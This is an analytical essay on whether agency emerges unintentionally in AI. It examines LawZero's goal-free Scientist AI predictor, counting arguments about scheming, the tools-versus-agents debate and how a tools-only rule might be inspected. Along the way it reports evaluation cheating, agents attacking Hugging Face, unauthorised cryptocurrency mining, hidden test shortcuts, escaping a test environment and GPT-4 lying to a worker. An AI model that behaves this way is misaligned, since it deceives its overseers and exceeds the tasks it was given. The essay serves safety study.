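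The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly thinks, from its own tests, that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, and not only on how capable it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted 475 cybersecurity tests and tried to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of them. Among the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, then rose to 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

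OpenAI's low cheating rates in Gray Swan's test don't show that the company has fixed the problem behind the July incident. The test used newer models and ordinary tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, with many impossible tasks, several days to work and hundreds of other agents to work with. A model that rarely cheats in ordinary conditions might still cheat under those conditions.

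### What would count as evidence about tools

The developers in both incidents had set out to build agents, so neither incident shows that a tool would start to act. But the lack of similar incidents among tools is not very reassuring, because a text predictor that planned internally but could only display its answer would never set off a firewall alarm.

A more useful test would compare versions of the same model from different stages of training. Researchers could give the model that ROME started from the same tools and tasks in a secure environment, and see whether it also mined cryptocurrency. If the behaviour appeared only after the model had learned from records of other agents, or only after reinforcement learning, a developer who left out that stage might avoid it. If the original model did so as soon as it had tools, the tendency would have come from earlier training, which would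 concern even developers who never meant to build an agent.

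## The formal case for a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and LawZero's scientific director, accepts that current training methods produce goals nobody chose. He and his colleagues argue that training AI differently could produce a powerful predictor without goals. If they are right, emergent agency results from how companies train AI and can be avoided even as AI becomes more capable.

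### Where agency comes from

LawZero contrasts implicit agency with explicit agency, which engineers add openly. For example, they might wrap a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is done. Anyone who reads the surrounding code can find that drive and remove it. An implicit drive is in the network's weights, where people can't easily find it.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, describe three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree.

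- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing.
- *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

Fornasiere and colleagues think that weakening any one pillar makes a system much less dangerous. Karnofsky's tool is limited mainly in its affordances, because it can only display its results. LawZero also wants to limit affordances, but it focuses mainly on removing goal-directedness.

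Its notion of a goal is broad. A classifier trained in the standard way to report probabilities has no preference, but it acquires one if its developer gives one class double weight. A system doesn't need to plan to have a goal in this sense, so the notion can also cover systems like Krueger and colleagues' two-number predictor.

### Learning from people without imitating them

LawZero calls its proposed system Scientist AI. Its central component is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

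Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before training, software would rewrite all the data in a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems would become factual statements, and everything else would become a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to write that it is, while the Predictor would learn only that many people say so.

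A second component, the Explainer, then proposes statements that might account for each record. For a record that someone claimed X, the proposals must include "X is true". Suppose 50 doctors write that a drug works. All 50 records would be explained if the drug does work, but an advertising campaign might also explain them, so the Predictor has to estimate how likely each explanation is. Training pushes its answers towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a wide range of possible explanations, favouring the shorter ones, and updating on all the data. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the network approximates them.

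The result differs from a language model in ways that matter for emergent agency. A user can ask whether X is true, not just what a person would say about X. The Predictor answers with a single number and keeps no memory of earlier questions, so it has no text of its own to plan ahead in, although the Explainer does. The Predictor also starts from random weights rather than an existing language model.

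Any agency the whole system needs goes into the scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

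### Training that ignores consequences

Accuracy alone doesn't rule out hidden goals. LawZero imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. The footballer can guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly.

The proposed safeguard, consequence-invariance, requires that nothing in training depend on what happens in the world because of the Predictor's answers. The rule covers each adjustment of the weights. It must also cover the choice between saved versions of the network, because the learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments began to change their environment when an outer loop chose between them. Later training runs may use observations made after release, but nobody may select the next Predictor for the effects its answers would have. Companies would find this rule hard to follow because they normally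 improve a product by keeping whatever works well in use.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Training penalises it for forecasting them wrongly, but not for which effects its answers have.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. They consider every way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and exchanges only futures the prior treats as equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers after any such swap, once the questions are relabelled to match. In their example, a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast sets the chance that it moves right, within limits, so any forecast within those limits makes itself true. A predictor could steer the counter to 5 by favouring "right" whenever the counter is below 5 and "left" whenever it is above, and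 its forecasts would be perfectly accurate. But swapping left and right exchanges equally likely futures, so a consequence-invariant predictor must pull towards −5 exactly as strongly as towards 5, and therefore can't have 5 as its target.

It could still steer the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap and says the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which it does not analyse. Escaping human oversight has no obvious mirror image, so the counter may be a more favourable case than the ones people worry about.

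### Predictions that make themselves true

Consequence-invariance keeps training from rewarding influence, but published forecasts will still influence people. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is below 20 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance if the forecast is higher, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent would then both be correct. A system that aims only for accuracy would have no reason to choose the harmless one, and it might choose 90 per cent if that made other things easier to predict.

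Bengio and colleagues deal with this by separating the question from the choice. The scaffold asks what the probability would be if it published 5 per cent, then if it published 90 per cent, and so on. In symbols, it looks for a number q such that

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's answer, y is the event, x is the context, and "do" means that someone sets the published value from outside. Each of these questions has one right answer, so the Predictor never has to choose between forecasts. If several values of q satisfy the equation, the scaffold chooses by a written rule that people can inspect, such as taking the safest. Sometimes no value does. If a warning would make the regulators step in, a high forecast would prevent the failure and a low one would allow it. The scaffold then publishes a value that comes as close as possible to satisfying the equation.

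This helps by moving the choice to where people can see it. But it works only if the Predictor accurately answers the hypothetical questions, most of which concern forecasts that nobody will ever publish. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the Bayesian posterior, which has no goals. Real training doesn't achieve this match exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, by more than a set amount compared with having it never answer. They calculate this increase using the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

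They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior's.

- *R_shell* is the fraction of dangerous predictors in the worst band, if one picks networks by setting their weights at random as developers do before training.
- *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous fraction within any band.

The main theorem is that, at every step of training,

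probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 10 million randomly set networks are dangerous in the most accurate band and 4 in 10 million in the next, and that no other band is worse. R_shell is then 4 in 10 million. If training raises these fractions by a factor of at most 50, they become at most 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50,000. Wherever training ends up, the overall probability is an average of such fractions, so it can't exceed the largest, 1 in 50,000, or 50 times R_shell. If training instead raised the fractions by a factor of 2.5 million, the bound would be 1, which excludes no probability.

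The proof is little more than this averaging step. Training moves networks from inaccurate bands to accurate ones, but this doesn't weaken the bound, because R_shell already refers to the worst band. For the same reason, the argument requires dangerous predictors to be rare among very accurate networks, not just among random ones, most of which can't do anything. The case for the system's safety depends on several steps, which are not all equally well supported.

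| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds, given a value for C_bad | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Supported by informal argument |
| C_bad is small | Supported by informal argument |
| The guardrail would be adequate if it used the ideal posterior | Assumed |
| The Predictor understands statements as people mean them | Assumed |

The assumption about the guardrail is important because many answers could each pass the check and still together cause serious harm. If that happened even with the ideal posterior, the most accurate predictors would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell could be close to 1.

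The paper also includes a simpler result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as the ideal guardrail. The result doesn't cover the predictors that training produces before that point.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* illustrates this with Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 such moves, random play wins with a probability of 1 in 10^200. Yet trained networks do win at Go, because their training rewarded winning. The rarity of coordinated errors is therefore reassuring only if nothing in training favours them, so the argument also needs consequence-invariance.

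Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only 1 in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They call this an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

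If the errors are not independent, however, the number could be very different. A network uses the same weights for every question, so one learned mistake, such as treating flattery as always harmless, could produce thousands of these errors together. If one predictor in 1,000 made that mistake, R_shell would be at least 0.001. Such a predictor would count as dangerous even if it had no goals, because the definition refers only to the resulting harm.

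### The dispute over counting arguments

This reasoning is a counting argument, a disputed type of argument which infers that training will probably produce a certain kind of system because there are more systems of that kind. Carlsmith used one in a report on "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. There are "more" possible schemers because a schemer could have almost any goal, whereas a system that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific one. Carlsmith took this as a reason for concern.

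Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Of all the ways to answer the 100 million problems that get those 992 right, the share that gets at least half of the others right is too small for standard software to calculate. By the counting argument, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add. Networks generalise even though they could fit their training data without doing so. Researchers have deliberately trained some that fit it almost perfectly but do little better than chance on new data. These often have weights close to those of a network trained in the ordinary way, which in one case got 98.5 per cent of new examples right.

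Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a classic puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle to illustrate the problem. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle fitted inside the circle is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on how one picks the line, so "random" has no meaning here until someone specifies the procedure.

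In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of counting arguments answer that the two counted the wrong things. They point out that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so a network that has learned to add may not be rare if one counts settings of the weights. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the middle position that a count is some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it resembles the way people train these systems.

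LawZero's argument has the same form as Carlsmith's but reaches a reassuring conclusion. Anyone who rejects the inference from "most possible systems are schemers" should be equally suspicious of an inference from "very few possible predictors are dangerous". But LawZero avoids the puzzle about the circle by specifying exactly how to pick a network. It counts settings of the weights using the distribution from which training starts. The theorem also doesn't assume that training picks evenly from a band, and C_bad measures how far training departs from an even pick.

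Belrose and Pope's objection therefore doesn't refute the bound, but it applies fully to the claim that C_bad is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that training depends only on quantities like the size of the errors and the slope of the loss, none of which marks a predictor as dangerous, so training could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation. Their argument is plausible, but accidental correlations are common. For example, a predictor that makes its users easier to predict might share features with one that is just good at modelling people.

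Work by one of the critics gives LawZero some support. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) examined the "volume hypothesis", that the chance of training finding a particular low-loss network is roughly proportional to the share of possible weights that behave like it. They found that networks that generalise badly occupy smaller regions, as the hypothesis predicts. They think the strictest version is probably false for real networks, but endorse a weaker one that compares whole regions. If it holds closely enough, C_bad would be modest, and the question would be how many of the accurate networks are dangerous.

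They also estimate that random weights would reproduce a small language model with 31 million parameters about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts. On this scale, a fraction of 1 in 10^20,000 is not obviously small. If training raised that fraction by a factor of 10^20,000, a tiny part of the overall increase it achieves, the bound would be worthless.

An appendix to LawZero's paper tries to show that the rarity of dangerous predictors would outweigh C_bad. In the simplest case, it treats a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction, in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions and 100 of them matter for the harm. On average, those 100 receive 0.01 per cent of the total squared error. If a predictor were dangerous only when half of its squared error fell on them, the appendix's formula would put the fraction of dangerous predictors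 below 1 in 10^849,000, and adding more questions would shrink it further. But if ten times the average, or 0.1 per cent, were enough, the formula gives only 1 in 10^304, and adding more questions hardly changes it. The paper expects the logarithm of C_bad to grow with the number of questions that matter for the harm. In the second case, the logarithm of the rarity grows in the same way, so the two could cancel out. The result therefore depends on how much of a predictor's error must fall on those questions to make it dangerous, which nobody knows.

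### A learned optimizer inside the Predictor

The Predictor could contain a learned optimizer with a goal of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues feared. Bengio and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether the errors come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary inaccuracy. In either case, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, and the bound covers every predictor that does so.

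The reply is sound as far as the theorem goes, but it makes the safety case depend entirely on R_shell. If search is a compact way to predict well, as Hubinger and colleagues argued, then a large share of the very accurate networks could be ones that search. Most of these would presumably search for better explanations of the data, which is what LawZero wants. The bound is reassuring only if very few search for ways to change the world and hide this in their answers.

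The loss may do little to reveal those few, because it averages over so many questions that 10,000 wrong answers among a billion would add very little to it. The paper requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, which helps, but the wrong answers could still be a small part of that group.

Belrose and Pope doubt that even an inner objective would lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. They argue that generating more plans would lead the system to exploit flaws in the classifier, for example by cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, rather than to blackmail the management. This is a fair warning against assuming that every system with an internal score will pursue ambitious goals. But their classifier had learned only from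 ordinary medical plans, and an optimizer inside a predictor that models people, companies and computers would have much more knowledge to use.

### Beliefs the Predictor can't put into words

A system may contain knowledge that its outputs do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". This problem matters here because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's reports about harm.

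LawZero's partial answer is to make the Predictor reason in sentences. The Explainer has to name the statements that an explanation relies on, the Predictor gives each a probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. A hidden agent would therefore have to appear in the explanations or make the overall answers less consistent. According to the paper, this doesn't cover beliefs that the network can't express in words.

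Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution. With enough data and computation, the Predictor might still leave out information it has learned, but people could trust its answer when it gives a statement a probability close to 0 or 1. Future harm is rarely that certain, so he would ask whether the probability of harm lies within a given range, which has a definite answer. If the Predictor is unsure of that answer, the system should not act. The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and a real Predictor could be confidently wrong about unusual cases.

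When asked which part of the programme would be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the statements drifts. The Predictor might come to use "this will cause harm" to mean something slightly different from what people mean by it. He has arguments against this happening but can't rule it out, and he suggests testing whether the Predictor uses words the way an ordinary language model does.

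### What remains to be built and tested

Nobody can train the Predictor as described until someone builds the software that contextualizes the text. The paper specifies what this software must achieve but provides no finished algorithm. This gap is serious because the claim that the Predictor won't absorb human goals depends on contextualization. If the software often recorded opinions as facts, or lost track of who said what, the Predictor might learn to imitate people.

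*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises the concern that the best answer to a question such as how to cure cancer might include building an agent to work on it. The guardrail is meant to catch dangerous answers like this, but it can do so only if it estimates the harm correctly. The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, since the same correlations can fit many causal explanations. The Predictor would partly avoid this problem by learning from records of experiments that people have already done. If those records left two theories equally plausible, it would have to report both, and people or other software would have to run an experiment to decide between them.

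LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The paper also leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact. *AI Safety* (2026) so treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, which would still need independent checks and controls on its actions.

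Bengio and colleagues propose tests but report no results. Researchers could train many predictors, group those with similar loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. They could also check whether anything visible to the training algorithm predicts which predictors in a group are dangerous. Such a link would suggest a large C_bad. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare. Finding none would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because even if one predictor in 100,000 were dangerous, a search of 1,000 would find none about 99 per cent of the time.

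## How far the claim weakens the proposal to build only tools

LawZero designed the Predictor so that someone could argue, step by step, that it has no goals. Most people who propose building only tools have a simpler plan, in which developers would keep training networks much as they do now but wouldn't build agents. This simpler plan depends on three separate claims.

- *Choice.* Developers could decide not to want agents.
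- *Recognition.* Developers could tell whether they had built one.
- *Enforcement.* A rule could keep everyone to tools.

Even if a network learns to plan without anyone intending it, its developers can still decline to give it a web browser, a bank account or a week-long task. The main obstacle to such restraint is commercial. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AI may not need to be an agent to outperform people, and mentions systems that only answer questions as one alternative. But it predicts that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous, because of economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight.

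The claim about recognition is harder to defend. Karnofsky pictured a program in which a programmer could see where the calculation ended and the execution began, but nobody can see this in a large neural network. Carlsmith compares the situation to a market for tables in which flammable wood is the only material, or the cheapest. People who want tables then have an incentive to make flammable ones, even if they would pay just as much for tables that don't burn. Similarly, developers who want only a good predictor could have an incentive to train a planner. Unlike a carpenter, who knows that wood burns, they might not realize that they had trained one.

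Inspectors can't enforce a rule that allows only tools when the developers themselves can't tell a tool from an agent. Inspectors also have less access to the system than its developers do, and a company that profits from an agent has a reason to call it a tool.

### Decisions inside a tool

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a system that only answers questions works better if it makes decisions. Some parts of an image are worth more computation than others, and some training examples teach a network much more. A network that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn little from another dog photo. Choosing what to compute and what to learn from is a decision problem, so the methods that train agents can also improve tools.

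The gains can be large. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand to get within about a degree. If it chooses the temperatures, it can start at 500, see whether the material melts, and halve the remaining range with each test, so it needs only ten tests. Branwen cites a theoretical result of this form, in which the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε on a simple problem falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε) if the system picks them.

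Branwen's argument gives a good reason to expect decision-making inside the best tools, but a much weaker reason to expect goals that concern the outside world. For example, a system that searches for a temperature by halving the range makes decisions, but money or power would not help it. Decision-making inside tools does make agents harder to recognize, because an inspector who finds a network comparing options may have found an agent or only a predictor that uses its computation efficiently.

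The decisions become more worrying as they extend from choosing among stored examples to requesting new data and running experiments. Branwen sees no firm boundary between an algorithm and its environment. Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, changes the traffic it reports on, because so many drivers follow its directions. If its developers also let it send drivers down unfamiliar roads to find out how fast those roads are, it would be experimenting on people to improve its accuracy.

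Bengio and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by separating the part of a system that acts from the part that must stay free of goals. Their system can search the web or query a database, but the code around the Predictor organises these actions by criteria that people can audit. If a trained component chooses the searches, its developers should reward it for improving the Predictor's training objective and not for any effect on the world. This would keep much of the benefit that Branwen describes, as long as the criteria also exclude harmful ways of gathering information.

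### Advice that would turn the tool into an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* considers a user who asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the user's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the user owns. For almost any goal, the best plan could therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets more intelligent. The plan need not be explicit about this. It might be a complicated project that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

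In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, one reader objects that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on. The reply is that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains.

Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on agency emerging from training. A program written line by line could produce the same plan if it searched widely enough and scored plans only by how well they achieved the goal. An inspector who looked only for planning that nobody designed would miss this danger. The user can still reject the plan, but only after noticing what it involves, and many users would accept it gladly. Companies also already turn language models into agents on purpose.

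Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that whether a tool would conceal part of its plan depends on how its developers score its advice. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the client carries it out and nothing otherwise. An honest description persuades half of all clients, so it earns 5 points on average. A description that plays down the risks persuades nine in ten and earns 9. Developers who train the tool on results will reward it for misleading people. Drexler proposes scoring advice by the result it would have if the client accepted it. Both descriptions then score 10, so the tool gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

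This safeguard is valuable, but it covers only the persuasion. A plan to turn the tool into an agent could still rank first on an honest list. Developers also need to apply the rule carefully, because they normally see a result only when a client accepts the advice. An adviser could therefore raise its average score by persuading only the clients for whom the plan would work best. Drexler adds that competition may favour advisers whose messages are appealing rather than useful. The same pressure appeared when developers rewarded chatbots for pleasing their users.

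### Whether training for effectiveness produces drive

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader claim in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and so can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. They expect a system to become more driven and behave more like an agent as training makes it more effective.

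Their evidence comes from language models that did things nobody had asked for. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other files. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment to get help solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots).

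In all these cases, somebody had given the model a task. The examples support a link between drive and training for results on tasks, but they are weak evidence about a network that learns only to predict. The link also varies, since Gray Swan found very different rates of cheating among capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that companies are making agents on purpose because users and investors want them. This is a strong reason to expect agents, but it doesn't show that a developer who wanted a tool would fail to get one.

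One answer to Branwen accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but holds that most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict. A network can make trillions of small adjustments while it learns to predict fixed data, far more than it could if it had to act in the world and wait for a result each time. On this view, a chatbot from the time of GPT-3.5 is a huge predictor made useful by a small amount of further training, with the predictor taking perhaps 99.9 per cent of the computation. If so, developers could have most of the intelligence without training the system to pursue any goal.

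If this is right, a powerful tool needs less drive than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. But anyone who has the predictor could then also make an agent with about a thousandth of the computation used to train the predictor. A small share of the computation can still have a large effect on behaviour. Ajayi and colleagues found that the assistant version of GLM-4.5 had far more orderly preferences than its base version. The predictor's share of the computation also falls as companies do more reinforcement learning, so a figure from the time of GPT-3.5 may be a poor guide to later systems.

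Even a system that plans may do so only while it has a task. Carlsmith distinguishes this "episodic" planning from open-ended planning, in which a system has continuing objectives of its own. An episodic planner might work out one action or a series of them, and have no aim once it has finished. It would have little reason to use good behavior during testing as a way to gain influence after release.

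Carlsmith thinks that short-term objectives would probably help. He also suggests that developers may find a short time horizon easier to produce and check than a more specific goal, because it is such a coarse property. But people have long-term projects, such as running factories and companies, and will want to automate them. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps also seems likely to produce longer-term aims. Krueger and colleagues found that rewarding only the current step doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A short task doesn't guarantee safety either. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and they needed only a few days to carry out the attack.

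### Services with narrow tasks

Drexler draws the opposite conclusion from the argument about effectiveness. He thinks training a system hard for a bounded task restricts what it can do, just as designing a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. On this view, an efficient translation system will be unable to plan a vehicle's route, because that ability would use resources without improving translation. If developers also penalise side effects and the use of computing power, stronger training leaves less capacity for anything unrelated to the task. Drexler therefore expects that many specialised services could together do everything people want from a general AI, including developing new services.

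Drexler disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about what developers will train for. Drexler assumes bounded tasks and a penalty for waste, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume ever harder problems that require initiative. Drexler's reasoning is also stronger against some kinds of emergent agency than others. A translation system that works out how a sentence will end before starting it is planning within its task, and pressure for efficiency may favour this. The same pressure works against a planner that also models its owners and the possibility of being shut down, unless doing so helps it translate.

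The development of language models fits poorly with Drexler's assumptions. Pretraining does not penalize unrelated abilities, because it rewards a model for predicting every kind of text, and companies then adapt one general model to many jobs. Carlsmith gives reasons why generality is useful. A manufacturer that changes its product would rather not replace all its robots, and people carry one phone instead of a separate torch, camera and microphone. But he thinks a system skilled at one kind of scientific research could be about as useful for curing cancer as a general one, and much less dangerous if it were bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy.

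Some of Drexler's controls would work even if nobody understood the network. Developers can control what information a system receives, and a system that has learned physics without any language can't work out the contents of a Wikipedia article. Developers can also monitor which other services the system uses. A system that organises food production will use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help with making neurotoxins should set off an alarm. Controls on information are much weaker for a model that has already read a large part of the internet. Monitoring can still work if the harm would require a service that someone is watching.

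Drexler writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and warns that connected services could develop unintended behaviour resembling an agent's. He thinks developers could learn to avoid the arrangements that cause this, and that doing so would be easier than controlling an agent that rewrites itself.

### When the claim matters most

The importance of emergent agency depends on what people would do on purpose. Let d be the probability that someone deliberately builds dangerous agents, and let e be the probability that dangerous agents emerge if nobody does. The total probability of dangerous agents is then

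d + (1 − d)e.

The second term is what emergence adds. The table sets e at 0.3 and varies d. All the numbers are invented and serve only to show how the two probabilities interact.

| Deliberate building (d) | Added by emergence | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.965 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Emergence hardly changes the total probability of dangerous agents if people are almost certain to build them anyway, but it more than doubles that probability, from 0.2 to 0.44, if restraint would otherwise mostly succeed. The claim therefore matters most to people designing a rule or treaty that they expect to work.

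The same formula gives the value of restraint. Suppose a rule lowers d from 0.95 to 0.2. If agents never emerged by accident, the total would fall by 0.75. With e at 0.3, the total falls by 0.525, from 0.965 to 0.44. Accidental emergence removes 30 per cent of the rule's benefit, so it is a poor argument against having a rule at all.

But e may not stay fixed when the rule comes in. Companies that can't sell agents might train their tools on longer problems and with more user feedback, to offer something nearly as good. If this raised e to 0.5, the total under the rule would be 0.6 and the reduction only 0.365. A rule that also restricted how companies train tools could lower e instead. Lowering e by a given amount reduces the total 16 times as much when d is 0.2 as when it is 0.95, because e affects the total only if nobody has built dangerous agents on purpose, and the chance of that is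 0.8 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

### What a tools-only rule would have to inspect

The simplest rule would look at what a product is for. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of law on AI agents, finds no widely adopted and binding legal definition of agentic AI, so it bases its own on the technical documents of six developers. Under this definition, an agentic system pursues defined goals by planning and carrying out actions in several steps, using tools, with little human help. This describes a product that somebody designed as an agent. It would probably not cover a text predictor that had learned to plan but could only display its answers.

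Rules can also leave gaps among deliberately built agents. *Mind The Gap* warns that if agents are defined by levels of autonomy, a rule covering only levels 4 and 5 would exempt those at level 3, which can use tools and carry out plans with several steps. Any cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on AI openness and safety, treats systems as agentic to varying degrees instead of using a yes-or-no definition.

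*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, looks for systems that can achieve a goal without precise instructions, affect the world with little human involvement, and act as if pursuing an objective. An inspector could check the first property by giving the system vague instructions, and the second by reading the product's permissions. Finding out whether the system pursues an objective, including one that nobody gave it, would require behavioural tests across many settings, and existing tests do not reliably distinguish a goal from a habit or a skill.

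The training signal is more promising to inspect, because people write it down. An inspector could ask whether a system's score depends on how users react, on what happens after they take its advice, or on data that its own outputs have changed. Like LawZero's rule for training the Predictor, the inspection would have to cover how developers choose between versions and settings as well as the official objective. It would also have to continue after release. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure to choose answers for their effects, and a company that began with a harmless predictor could introduce such training in a routine update.

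Even a training signal that doesn't reward pursuing goals would not guarantee that a model is only a tool. Models trained only to predict fixed documents learn to plan a few words ahead and to imitate people who have goals. A company may also start from another developer's model and know little about how that developer trained it. A serious rule would therefore have to require an examination of the network's internals as well as its training signal.

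Here the available methods could catch some violations but couldn't rule out others. Researchers found the Sokoban network's plan partly because they knew the game and guessed correctly what a plan would look like. Nobody knows what form a plan about shutdown or money would take inside a large language model. Drexler suggests training a second network to extract a particular kind of information from the first. He excludes representations that are "adversarially opaque", meaning that they resist being read, though these would be the most dangerous to miss.

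Inspectors would also need far more access than outsiders had in early 2025. Only 19.4 per cent of the systems in *The AI Agent Index* disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 per cent reported external safety evaluations. Every system in the index was known to be agentic, and a company that believes it sells a tool has even less reason to invite an inspection.

Some recent proposals rely less on detecting agency. In *Keep the Future Human*, last revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) argues against building superintelligence or AI that matches people in every area. According to the proposal's website, nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until their security can be guaranteed. The chapter *Engineering the future* favours building many other forms of AI, provided they remain human tools.

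Emergent agency affects some of these permitted tools much more than others. Tests can measure a system's intelligence and generality fairly directly, but a tendency to act on its own could develop unnoticed. The riskiest permitted tool would be a highly intelligent, general system that qualified only because it seemed to have little autonomy. If it turned out to be a planner, it would have all the properties that the rule was meant to keep apart, whereas a narrow system that learned to plan would still lack generality.

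*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, describes how developers could keep even a deliberately built agent narrow. They could train it on limited data for one job, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot, and allow it only the actions that job requires. A separate predictor without goals could then check whether a proposed action might cause harm. Some risk would remain, according to the paper, partly because narrow systems might collude with one another. But these limits would still restrict a system that turned out to be an agent, so they don't depend on proving that it is a tool. Developers would have to give up general-purpose assistants, so the commercial pressure to build agents would also work against these limits.
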